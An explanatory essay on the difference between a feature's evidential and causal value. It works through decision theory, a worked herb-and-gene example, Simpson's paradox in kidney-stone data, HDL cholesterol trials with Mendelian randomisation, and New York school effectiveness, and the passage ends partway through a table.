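# Evidential and Causal Value of Features Correlated with Outcomes

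## The two values of a feature

Evidential value and causal value are two ways to score a feature, which is any property, habit or act that a person or thing may have or lack. A feature's evidential value is how good a result one should expect on learning that the feature is present. Its causal value is how good a result one should expect if someone brought the feature about from outside and everything the feature does not affect stayed the same.

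A feature's evidential and causal values are often the same or nearly so. Good brakes are a sign of a safe ride mainly because they make the ride safer. But a feature can also be correlated with good or bad results without producing them. An expensive watch is a sign of a comfortable retirement, though buying one doesn't increase the buyer's pension. In such cases the two values differ, sometimes so much that, of two features, the one with the higher evidential value has the lower causal value. Statisticians deal with this difference whenever they ask whether a correlation reflects an effect, and philosophers have built two competing theories of rational choice on it.

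### Outcomes and expected utility

An outcome is a result that someone cares about, and its utility is a number for how much that person cares. Sums of money are a poor substitute for utility. In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Titelbaum imagines someone with empty pockets on a cold night who needs exactly $1 for the bus. A stranger offers either a dollar or a coin flip that pays $2.02 on heads. The flip is worth $1.01 on average, but taking the dollar looks sensible because it has the higher expected utility. Suppose that having no money is worth 0 units to this person, $1 is worth 100, and $2.02 is worth only 102, since the person has no urgent use for the extra money. The flip then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 102 = 51 units, compared with 100 for the sure dollar.

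That 51 is an expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. It is an estimate. The average over many such flips would tend towards 51, though no single flip would yield exactly that.

The probabilities in the sum have to depend on the feature being valued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who overlooks this. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether the result will be a pass or a fail, and concludes that it is better not to study. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, assigns values to the outcomes. Passing is worth 5 without studying and only 1 with it, because studying is no fun. Failing is worth −2 without studying and −8 with it. Not studying is therefore better given either result. But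 the student is 90% confident of passing after studying and only 20% confident otherwise, so the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

One way to interpret "the probability of passing if the student studies" is as a conditional probability. The conditional probability P(o | F), read "the probability of o given F", is P(o and F) divided by P(F), or the share of cases with F in which o also holds. It measures how often o occurs when F does, regardless of why they occur together.

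The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coin of unknown bias to illustrate the problem. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. Suppose the coin is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads. Before any toss, the probability of heads on the second is 0.5. If the first lands heads, the coin is probably the one biased toward heads, and the probability of heads on the second rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Someone who wanted heads on the second toss would therefore be glad to see heads on the first, but would gain nothing by turning the coin heads up after the first toss.

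### Common causes and interventions

A causal graph shows why things are correlated. Each item is a point, and an arrow runs from one item to another when the first influences the second. In the case of a household barometer, low air pressure lowers the needle and also brings storms, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. No arrow joins the needle and the storm. Air pressure influences both, so it is their common cause, which is why a low needle and a storm tend to occur on the same day. Titelbaum calls a graph of this shape a causal fork. The correlation between the needle and the storm is called a spurious correlation because it does not come from any effect of the needle on the weather.

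Someone who has already measured the pressure with a better instrument learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer's needle. The pressure is then said to "screen off" the needle from the storm.

Now suppose somebody opens the glass and pushes the needle down with a finger. This does not cause a storm. Pushing the needle is an intervention, written do(F), which sets the feature from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it.

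Seeing a low barometer needle and pushing the needle low with a finger lead to very different expectations about storms. Conditioning on a low needle means selecting, from the days as they happened, those on which the needle was low. On those days the pressure moved the needle as usual, so most of them are days of low pressure, and storms are common among them. Because the pressure has already acted on the needle before the days are selected, people say that conditioning keeps the arrows into a feature. A finger pushes the needle down on fine days as readily as on foul ones, so the needle's position no longer bears any relation to the pressure. The diagram for this case omits the arrow from pressure to needle but keeps the arrows that leave the needle. If a neighbour takes in the washing whenever the needle is low, the neighbour will also take it in when a finger has pushed the needle down,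 and that is a genuine effect of the needle.

Ordinary language marks the same difference by the mood of the verb. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* asks the reader to suppose that Germany's attempts to develop nuclear weapons in the Second World War had succeeded in 1944. One way to do this is to ask what would have happened if they had succeeded. Hitler would probably have used the weapons, and he might have won. The other way is to add the supposition to everything one already believes, including the fact that he used no such weapons, and conclude that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. The first way resembles intervening, because one changes a single thing, leaves the past alone up to that point, and works forwards. The second resembles conditioning, because one still treats the supposed fact as evidence about other facts.

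The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) explains P(y | do(x)) as the probability that y would occur if someone enforced the condition x uniformly over the population. A controlled experiment normally measures this probability, because the experimenter assigns the treatment at random, which breaks any link between the treatment and its usual causes.

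Pearl insists on a separate notation for causation because the ordinary language of probability cannot express even the simple fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. P(disease | symptom) and P(symptom | disease) are both high, and neither shows which one causes the other. More data of the same kind would not help, because, Pearl argues, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Any causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observation cannot test without experiment.

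### The two formulas

With these pieces the definitions are short. Write u(o and F) for the utility of getting outcome o together with feature F. Then:

Evidential value of F = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | F) × u(o and F)

Causal value of F = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | do(F)) × u(o and F)

The utility term depends on F as well as o because a feature can be pleasant or tiresome in itself, as studying is for the student. The two lines differ only in their probabilities, so the two values are equal whenever P(o | F) equals P(o | do(F)) for every outcome.

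In the student's exam, the evidential and causal values are the same, 0.1 and −0.6, if the gap between 90% and 20% comes entirely from the effect of studying. They differ if, for example, conscientious people study more and also do better in exams for other reasons. The conditional probabilities would then partly reflect conscientiousness, and studying would look more effective than it is.

Evidential value is also called news value. Titelbaum explains the name with the example of a fan whose favourite player has been out for weeks with an injury. Whether it is good news that he is playing tonight depends on how likely he is to have fully healed, given that he is playing, and on how bad it would be if he had not. The fan can calculate this without having any say in who plays, and having a say would not change the result, because the calculation does not depend on who decides. Evidential value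 therefore applies as easily to the weather, or to the colour of a stranger's eyes, as to one's own acts.

When P(F) is zero, only the causal value exists, because the standard formula for conditional probability divides by P(F). In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) treats this as a difficulty for the evidential approach, since a person who is certain to do one thing cannot use the standard formula to compare the news values of the things they are certain not to do. Joyce replaces the standard conditional probability with a more general kind that stays defined when P(F) is zero. A probability under intervention needs no such change, because one can ask what would follow from setting a feature that nobody has ever had.

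### The herb example

A small invented case shows how far apart the two values can lie, and every step in it can be checked by hand.

Half of a population carries a certain gene. Carriers chew a certain herb with probability 0.8, and everyone else chews it with probability 0.2. Carriers fall ill with probability 0.5, and everyone else with probability 0.1. Chewing has no effect on the illness. Falling ill is worth −100, chewing is a small pleasure worth +5, and nothing else matters. The graph has the same structure as the barometer's, with arrows from gene to chewing and from gene to illness, and none between chewing and illness.

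In a population of 1,000 that matches these probabilities exactly, the numbers are as follows.

| Group | People | Of whom fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers who chew | 400 | 200 |
| Carriers who do not chew | 100 | 50 |
| Non-carriers who chew | 100 | 10 |
| Non-carriers who do not chew | 400 | 40 |

Of the 500 people who chew, 210 fall ill, so P(ill | chews) = 210/500 = 0.42. Of the 500 who do not chew, 90 fall ill, so P(ill | does not chew) = 90/500 = 0.18. An observer who recorded only chewing and illness would see that chewers fall ill at more than twice the rate of non-chewers.

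The same figures come out of the probabilities directly. Among chewers the share of carriers is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. (This happens to equal the share of carriers who chew, but only because half the population carries the gene and half of it chews.) The chance of illness for a chewer is therefore a mixture of the carriers' risk and the non-carriers' risk in the proportion of four to one:

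P(ill | chews) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

For someone who does not chew the proportion is reversed:

P(ill | does not chew) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

A chewer who falls ill ends up with −100 + 5 = −95, and a chewer who stays well with +5. Putting these into the first formula gives the evidential values:

Chewing: 0.42 × (−95) + 0.58 × 5 = −39.9 + 2.9 = −37

Not chewing: 0.18 × (−100) + 0.82 × 0 = −18

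Learning that somebody chews is bad news because it lowers the expectation from −27.5, the average over the whole population, to −37. Learning that the person does not chew raises it to −18.

For the causal values, suppose that an experimenter takes the same 1,000 people and tosses a fair coin for each. Heads means that the person chews and tails means that the person does not, whatever he or she would have done otherwise. The coin pays no regard to genes. One should therefore expect 250 carriers and 250 non-carriers among the 500 who have to chew, and of these 125 + 25 = 150 will fall ill. The other 500 have the same make-up and the same 150 cases. Hence

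P(ill | do(chews)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

and P(ill | do(does not chew)) is 0.30 as well. The second formula then gives

Chewing: 0.30 × (−95) + 0.70 × 5 = −28.5 + 3.5 = −25

Not chewing: 0.30 × (−100) + 0.70 × 0 = −30

| | P(ill) on learning it | Evidential value | P(ill) on bringing it about | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chews | 0.42 | −37 | 0.30 | −25 |
| Does not chew | 0.18 | −18 | 0.30 | −30 |

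The two rankings are opposite. By evidential value, not chewing is better by 19. By causal value, chewing is better by 5.

The equations for 0.42 and 0.30 show what the missing arrow does. Both mix the carriers' risk of 0.5 with the non-carriers' risk of 0.1, and only the weights differ. Conditioning weights the carriers by P(gene | chews), which is 0.8, because the arrow from gene to chewing is still in place and chewing is a clue to the gene. Intervening weights them by P(gene), which is 0.5, because with that arrow gone chewing is a clue to nothing. One can put this in terms of the whole model. The probability of any combination of gene, chewing and illness is the product

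P(gene) × P(chewing | gene) × P(illness | gene)

To intervene on chewing, one strikes out the middle factor, fixes chewing at the chosen setting, and leaves the other two factors alone.

The gap of 19 on the evidential side combines the +5 that chewing itself contributes with −100 × (0.42 − 0.18) = −24, which comes from chewing's correlation with the gene. The two rankings therefore disagree only when the pleasure of chewing is worth between 0 and 24, so that the spurious part outweighs a real advantage. Chewing would rank higher on both counts if its pleasure were worth more than 24, and lower on both if it were unpleasant.

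The first table also shows screening off. Among carriers, chewers and non-chewers fall ill at the same rate of one in two. Among non-carriers, both fall ill at a rate of one in ten. Chewing is better by exactly 5 in each group (−45 against −50 for carriers, and −5 against −10 for non-carriers). Yet chewers do far worse than non-chewers in the population as a whole, because most chewers are carriers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In Titelbaum's baseball example, David Justice had a better batting average than Derek Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, but Jeter had the better average over the two years combined, because far more of Jeter's at-bats came in 1996, when both men hit better.

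This analysis assumes that the causal graph is correct. The record of who chewed and who fell ill fits equally well with a different graph, in which there is no gene and chewing itself raises the risk of illness from 0.18 to 0.42. The evidential values would stay the same, because they depend only on the record and the utilities. The causal values would be −37 and −18, because chewing would cause the extra risk.

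A person may not know which story is true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised this problem about smoking in a 1972 letter, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both. If the two stories about the herb are equally likely, the probability of illness is 0.36 if one sets chewing to "yes" and 0.24 if one sets it to "no". The causal values become −31 and −24, while the evidential values remain at −37 and −18, so not chewing is better on either measure. Chewing has the higher causal value only if the probability of the harmful story is below 5/24, or about 21%. Causal value therefore requires an opinion about causes as well as correlations, and a person who is unsure about the causes has to average over the possibilities.

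The herb example is a simplified version of the case Stalnaker had in mind. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that in the 1950s, tobacco companies responded to news of smokers' much higher cancer rates by suggesting that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but the example assumes the companies were right. The chapter gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, with a probability of cancer of 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The evidential value of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining is −2. But under the companies' hypothesis, smoking doesn't change the risk of cancer, so its causal value is 1 higher than that of abstaining. In Titelbaum's milder version, a man at a bar hesitates over a third cocktail. He would enjoy it, but people who order a third tend to have addictive personalities, and such people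 tend to become smokers, which he very much wants to avoid.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Now suppose the feature is an act that the person is free to do or not. Someone in the herb population has the leaf, does not know whether they carry the gene, and is deciding whether to chew it. Which of the two values should guide the choice?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest evidential value, which on the figures above is leaving the herb alone. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest causal value, which is chewing the herb. Both theories are about what it is rational to do given one's beliefs and desires, not what people in fact do. In a great many everyday decisions, the probabilities in the two formulas match, so the two theories lead to the same choice.

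The evidential formula came first. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated acts as propositions, like any other statement that might be true, and assigned each proposition a number he called its desirability. Schwarz gives the central rule in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by the probability of each given that one of the two is true. For example, "This person chews" can be true with illness or without it. The first case has desirability −95 and weight 0.42, the second has desirability 5 and weight 0.58, and the average is again −37. The first of the two formulas computes Jeffrey's desirability.

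Jeffrey had a good reason to use conditional probabilities. An earlier theory, by the statistician Leonard Savage, weighted outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of the states of the world. This works only if the states do not depend on the acts, so it fails for the student who declines to study. Jeffrey's formula handles that case correctly, but it treats every kind of dependence the same way, including dependence due to a common cause.

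That became a problem in 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. The choice is therefore strong evidence about something it can no longer affect. Stalnaker wrote his letter in response. He proposed keeping the expected-utility formula but replacing the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen".

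Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked out the proposal and named the two quantities V and U, as many philosophers still do. V, for value, uses conditional probabilities and measures how welcome the news of an act would be. U, for utility, uses the probabilities of Stalnaker's conditionals and measures how effective the act is in getting what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls V auspiciousness and U efficacy. Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the genuine expected utility. Later causal decision theorists have defined the causal quantity in several other ways, some without such conditionals.

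In the herb example, V is the evidential value and U the causal value. Since chewing has no influence on the illness, the probability that one would fall ill is the same whether or not one were to chew, and equals the overall probability of falling ill, 0.30. U is therefore −25 for chewing and −30 for not chewing, as in the coin-tossing experiment.

Joyce argues against the view that evidentialists want good news while causalists want good results. He proves that a single set of axioms can serve as the foundation for both theories, with one formula for value that leaves open which kind of supposition to use. Ordinary conditional probability gives EDT, and a causal kind of supposition gives CDT. On Joyce's account, the evidentialist and the causalist may agree that the illness is worth −100 and the herb +5. They disagree about whether someone deciding whether to chew should think about the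 act as something they might learn or as something they might bring about.

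## Why a feature's observed outcomes can misstate its effect

In the herb example, the chewers average −37 and the non-chewers −18. A plain comparison therefore makes chewing look 19 worse, even though it leaves every chewer 5 better off. Some short algebra explains the discrepancy, and it applies to any feature and any outcome that can be averaged.

### The decomposition

Every person has two possible results, one with the feature and one without it, and only one of them ever happens. Write Y1 for the utility a person would get with the feature and Y0 for the utility the same person would get without it. Someone who compares the two groups is computing

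average Y1 of those who have the feature − average Y0 of those who lack it

Now subtract the average Y0 of those who have the feature, add it back again, and regroup the terms:

Observed difference = (average Y1 of those who have it − average Y0 of those who have it) + (average Y0 of those who have it − average Y0 of those who lack it)

The first bracket is the feature's effect on the people who have it. The second is the baseline difference, which the two groups would have shown if nobody had the feature.

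In the herb example, chewing does not affect the illness, so 42% of the chewers would have fallen ill without the herb too, and their average would have been −42. The effect on the chewers is −37 − (−42) = +5. The baseline difference is −42 − (−18) = −24. Together they give the observed figure:

−19 = +5 − 24

The −42 appears in no record because nobody can observe what would have happened to the chewers if they hadn't chewed. In this example, it follows from the stipulation that chewing does not affect the illness. For a real feature, researchers have to estimate that number, and most methods for separating effects from correlations are ways to estimate it.

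The first bracket covers only the people who chew, so it can also differ from the causal value of chewing minus that of not chewing, which is the average effect over the whole population. In the herb example both are 5. But suppose only carriers of the gene enjoy the taste, so that chewing is worth 5 to a carrier and nothing to anyone else. The average effect on chewers is then 4, because four fifths of them are carriers, while the average over everyone is 2.5, because only half the population carries the gene. An analyst who fully removed the baseline difference would still overestimate the average effect of everyone chewing the herb.

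Assigning the feature by coin toss addresses both problems. The two groups then have the same average Y0, apart from chance differences, and those who get the feature are a random sample of everyone.

### Where the baseline difference comes from

The baseline difference in risk between chewers and non-chewers of the herb comes from a common cause, the gene. Carriers are 60 percentage points more common among chewers, and carrying the gene raises the risk of illness by 40 percentage points, so the baseline difference in risk is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

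This product limits what a common cause can explain. Neither factor can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the gap. In the textbook's invented example, the risk of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for abstainers. For the tobacco companies' gene to explain all of that gap by itself, it must be at least 60 percentage points more common among smokers than among abstainers, and it must also raise the risk of cancer by at least 60 points. Geneticists can look for a gene that meets both conditions.

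A feature and an outcome can be correlated because they share a cause. In 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported in *Nature* that small children who slept with a light on were much more likely to become short-sighted. A later study at Ohio State University found no such effect, but it did find that short-sighted parents were more likely both to leave a light on and to have short-sighted children.

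Sometimes the outcome causes the feature. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people are ill on Monday morning. Later that day, 60 of the ill people go to the doctor, and 90 of the healthy people go for check-ups. Of the 150 visitors, 40% are ill, compared with 4.7% (40 people) of the 850 who stay at home. Visiting the doctor is therefore evidence of illness, but the visits cannot have caused illnesses that began before them.

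Now suppose the doctor cures 20 of the 60 sick visitors by Friday, and nobody else's health changes. On Friday 40 of the 150 visitors (26.7%) are still ill, compared with the same 4.7% of those who stayed at home. The visits lowered the visitors' illness rate by 13.3 percentage points, but it started 35.3 points above the rate for those who stayed at home. It is therefore still 22 points higher on Friday, which makes an effective doctor appear harmful. Recording when people were ill allows a fairer comparison. Monday's illness is a common cause of the visit and of Friday's illness, so we should compare people who had the same health on Monday. Among people ill on Monday, two thirds of the visitors are still ill on Friday, compared with all of those who stayed at home.

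A correlation can also arise from how cases are selected for observation. Suppose that talent for mathematics and talent for sport are unrelated, and that half of all people have each. Of 400 people, 100 have both talents, 100 are good only at mathematics, 100 are good only at sport, and 100 have neither talent. A researcher studies the students of a college that admits only the 300 people with at least one talent. Of the 200 students who are good at mathematics, half are good at sport. All 100 students who are not good at mathematics are good at sport, because the college would not have admitted them otherwise.

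| | Good at sport, all 400 people | Good at sport, the 300 students |
|---|---|---|
| Good at mathematics | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Not good at mathematics | 100 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

So within the college, mathematical talent is evidence against athletic talent, though neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Teaching mathematics to all 300 students would leave 200 of them good at sport, as before. The correlation is still useful for prediction. A coach who knows that someone attends this college, and then learns that the person is good at mathematics, should lower the estimate of their sporting ability. Outside the college, the coach would have no reason to change the estimate.

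Chance can also produce a gap in outcomes when a feature has no effect. Suppose that four people have a feature and four do not, and that a fair coin toss decides whether each person succeeds. The success rates of the two groups will differ by 50 percentage points or more in 74 of 256 equally likely cases, or about 29% of the time. With 400 people in each group, a gap of even 10 points occurs in only about one in 200 samples. More data fixes this problem but not the others, so even in a sample of a million herb-chewers, 42% would still fall ill.

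Chance is most likely to mislead when people search through many features and report the best. If 20 unrelated features each have a 29% chance of showing a 50-point gap, at least one of them almost certainly will. From 1936 to 2000, the result of the Washington football team's last home game before a presidential election matched the election's outcome 17 times in a row, a streak that ended in 2004. A fair coin would match all 17 about once in 131,000 attempts. That is impressive for a rule someone stated in 1936, but much less so for one picked out afterwards from an enormous number of sporting records.

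### Simpson's paradox in the treatment of kidney stones

Comparing similar cases can reverse an apparent effect as well as shrink it. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones. Treatment counted as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. Open surgery, treatment A, succeeded in 273 of 350 patients, or 78%. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, treatment B, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 289 of 350, or 83%.

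Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, used these patients as an example of the reversal named in the title. It appears when one splits them by the size of their stones:

| | A: open surgery | B: puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

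Open surgery had a higher success rate than removal through a small puncture for both small and large kidney stones, but a lower success rate overall. Large stones are harder to clear with either treatment, and three quarters of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who had the puncture procedure.

Weighting each treatment's rates by the share of each stone size among all 700 patients compares the treatments on the same mix of patients. Of the 700, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large stones.

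A: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% ≈ 83%

B: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% ≈ 78%

The two overall figures have almost exactly swapped. The decomposition also favors A, though the calculation is slightly different. If A's patients had received B, and had fared as B's patients with stones of the same size did, 73.2% of them would have had a successful result instead of 78%. The effect of A on the people who had it is then +4.8 points. The baseline difference is 73.2 − 82.6 = −9.4 points, because A's patients had the harder stones. Adding the two gives the observed difference of −4.6 points.

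Both calculations assume that, among patients with stones of the same size, those who had A and those who had B would have done equally well under the same treatment. That may be false if surgeons also considered other things when choosing a treatment, such as the patient's age or the position of the stone, and the data in the table don't rule this out. The sample is also small. Only 80 patients with large stones had B, and the 4-point gap between treatments for large stones has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 6 points. The table illustrates well how a comparison can reverse, but it is rather weak evidence that open surgery was better.

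Even if it was, a higher success rate is only part of a treatment's causal value. Charig, Webb and colleagues put the cost to Britain's National Health Service at £3,500 per patient for open surgery and £1,861 for the puncture. If open surgery really does succeed about five percentage points more often, each additional success costs about £30,000. They favoured a third method, which breaks up the stones with shock waves from outside the body. It succeeded in 92% of 328 patients and cost £1,789 per patient. That 92% is also unadjusted, so it may partly reflect the size of the stones treated.

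### When to adjust

The reweighting is an instance of a general formula. If Z is the thing one adjusts for, then

P(o | do(F)) = the sum, over all values z of Z, of P(z) × P(o | F and z)

In the herb example, the same formula gave 0.30 with the gene as Z. But the formula is correct only for a suitable Z, and you can't tell from the table of numbers whether Z is suitable.

The numbers in the kidney-stone table can support the opposite conclusion if the labels change. Suppose a coin toss decided each patient's treatment, and the rows separate patients who stayed free of infection afterwards (the "small stones" row) from patients who caught one (the "large stones" row). Now 270 of B's patients escape infection, against only 87 of A's. Since treatment was assigned by coin toss, that difference is due to B, and B's overall lead of 83% to 78% is a fair measure of its effect. Reweighting the rows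 would give A a 5-point lead by assuming its patients had far fewer infections than they actually do under A. The right answer reverses, even though the arithmetic is the same, because stone size comes before the treatment and influences the surgeon's choice, while infection comes after the treatment and is one of the ways the treatment acts.

Adjusting for a common effect does a different kind of harm, as the college example shows. Among all 400 people, mathematical and athletic talent are uncorrelated, which is the correct result. An analyst who controls for college attendance compares students with other students, which creates a negative correlation between the two talents.

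Adjusting for a variable can bias the estimate of a feature's effect even when the variable came before the feature. Suppose anxious parents often take their children to a clinic, and children with weak lungs often go there too. Anxious parents also give their children vitamins, which do nothing, and weak lungs lead to asthma. Vitamins and asthma are unrelated among children in general. But among children with a clinic record, those with anxious parents are less likely to have weak lungs, since many went only because their parents were anxious. So in this group, the children who take vitamins have less asthma. Adjusting for the clinic visit therefore makes the vitamins look protective, even though the visit came before both the vitamins and the asthma.

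A sound adjustment uses variables that the feature does not influence and that together block every connection between feature and outcome except the feature's own effect. It must not open new connections like the one in the clinic. It needs data in every group. If surgeons had used B only on small stones, no reweighting could estimate how well B works on large ones. The analyst must also have measured the common causes. When an important one is missing from the data, researchers usually look for variation in the feature that is unrelated to that cause, such as variation created by a deliberate experiment or a lottery. They have done this for two features that looked valuable in ordinary records.

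### HDL cholesterol

The cholesterol that high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry in the blood has long been called "good cholesterol" because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles have more heart attacks. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) pooled records from more than 25,000 people. An HDL cholesterol level one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher went with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.62), where the odds are the number of people who have one divided by the number who do not.

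Doctors had reason to hope that HDL itself lowered cardiovascular risk. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, a digest for practising physicians, low HDL remains a risk factor even in patients whose LDL is low because they take statins. Torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL by blocking a protein called CETP, made it possible to test this hope. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to take either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone.

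After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. The records had linked both changes to better outcomes. But patients on torcetrapib had major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of the other patients (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44, roughly the range of values that are plausible given the data), and they died at 1.58 times the rate (1.14 to 2.19). The investigators stopped the trial early.

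Because the trial assigned torcetrapib at random, the drug almost certainly caused the harm. But the trial left open whether raising HDL is itself beneficial. An intervention on HDL, in the strict sense, would raise HDL and change other things only through HDL. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Barter and colleagues saw evidence that the drug had effects unrelated to its target, but they couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

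Voight and colleagues studied the question using Mendelian randomisation, which relies on the fact that a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. The method requires a genetic variant that changes HDL, shares no common cause with heart attacks, and can affect heart attacks only through HDL. The gene in the herb example would fail the last requirement because it causes illness directly.

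About 2.6% of people carry a variant of the gene *LIPG* that raises HDL by roughly 0.29 standard deviations. Voight and colleagues found no association between the variant and LDL, blood pressure, body weight, diabetes or several other risk factors. The observed odds ratio for heart attack is 0.62 per standard deviation of HDL. If HDL caused that whole association, carriers should have an odds ratio of about 0.87 (0.62 raised to the power 0.29). In 20 studies of 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, the carriers' odds ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

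They then combined 14 common variants that affect HDL but not LDL or triglycerides (another fat in the blood) into a score and tested it in up to 12,482 cases and 41,331 controls. They ran the same analysis with 13 variants for LDL to check that the method could detect an effect that trials had already found.

| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio in ordinary records | Odds ratio when genes make the difference |
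|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The check worked, and the HDL estimate was close to 1, but its interval is wide enough to include a 30% reduction, though not the full 38%. The *LIPG* result is more precise but concerns only one way of raising HDL. Voight and colleagues therefore concluded that some genetic mechanisms that raise HDL do not seem to lower the risk.

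Later work has mostly pointed the same way, with exceptions. *CANHEART*, a commentary on the HDL question, reports that drugs of torcetrapib's class and slow-release niacin, which also raises HDL, failed to improve patients' outcomes in several large trials. Researchers in Uppsala who followed a group of men for 40 years from age 50 found, in *Impact of risk factors for major cardiovascular diseases* (2021), that HDL predicted heart attacks on its own but not after they adjusted for LDL, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors. This result cannot decide the matter by itself, because one would expect it if HDL were merely a sign of risk, but also if HDL acted partly by lowering triglycerides, which were among the factors they held constant.

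Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014), in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, reported results more favourable to HDL, suggesting that it may protect the heart independently of LDL and triglycerides. They estimated the effects of all three fats jointly from 185 genetic variants, keeping those that affect several fats. Their data covered 22,233 cases of coronary disease and 64,762 controls.

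Evidence from single genes is also inconsistent. According to the 2022 review *HDL Is Not Dead Yet*, carriers of a rare variant of *SCARB1* have higher HDL and more heart disease, while two common variants that reduce CETP activity are associated with higher HDL and less heart disease. The CETP result is hard to interpret because the common CETP variant that Voight and colleagues examined also lowers LDL.

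Researchers have more recently studied which HDL particles matter. The 2025 review *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* describes two genetic studies in which larger HDL particles were associated with a higher risk of disease, and the cholesterol in medium-sized particles with a lower risk. If these findings hold up, the total HDL level combines features with opposite effects, and the effect of raising it depends on how one does so. The evidence that raising total HDL prevents heart attacks is currently weak. A low reading still indicates higher risk, so a doctor has good reason to use it when assessing a patient.

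### Schools and their pupils

Parents who choose a school by its exam results face a problem similar to the one in the kidney stone example, because those results depend on who attends the school as well as on what it does for them. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues studied 270,157 applicants to New York City's public high schools in *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). Each applicant could list up to 12 programmes in order of preference, and the city's matching procedure gave most of them no reason to misstate that order, so the lists are a good measure of how popular each of 316 schools was.

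The economists write a school's average result as the sum of three parts. Peer quality is how well its pupils would have done, on average, at a typical school. The school's effect is how much it raises or lowers an average pupil's result. Match is any extra benefit its own pupils get because the school suits them. Peer quality corresponds to the baseline difference in the decomposition above, and match allows for effects that vary from person to person.

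To separate peer quality from the schools' own effects, the researchers compared pupils with the same earlier test scores, sex, race, family circumstances and neighbourhood income. In a second version they also used the preference lists, reasoning that families who apply to the same schools probably resemble each other in ways the data don't record. On the state's mathematics exam, peer quality by itself accounted for nearly half of the variance in school averages, and the schools' effects accounted for 28%. Much of the rest arose because the two tended to rise together (correlation 0.59). For graduation rates, peer quality accounted for 83% of the variance.

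These estimates rely on adjustment, so any doubts about adjustment apply to them too. The city broke ties between otherwise equal applicants at random, so Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues could check what happened to pupils who were sent by lottery to a school with a higher average. A forecast coefficient of 1 would mean that a pupil moved by lottery to a school scoring 10 points higher gains 10 points, and a coefficient of 0 would mean that the pupil gains nothing.

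| Outcome | Raw school averages | After adjusting for pupils' characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| PSAT, a preliminary college-entrance test | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Graduation | 0.33 | 0.91 |

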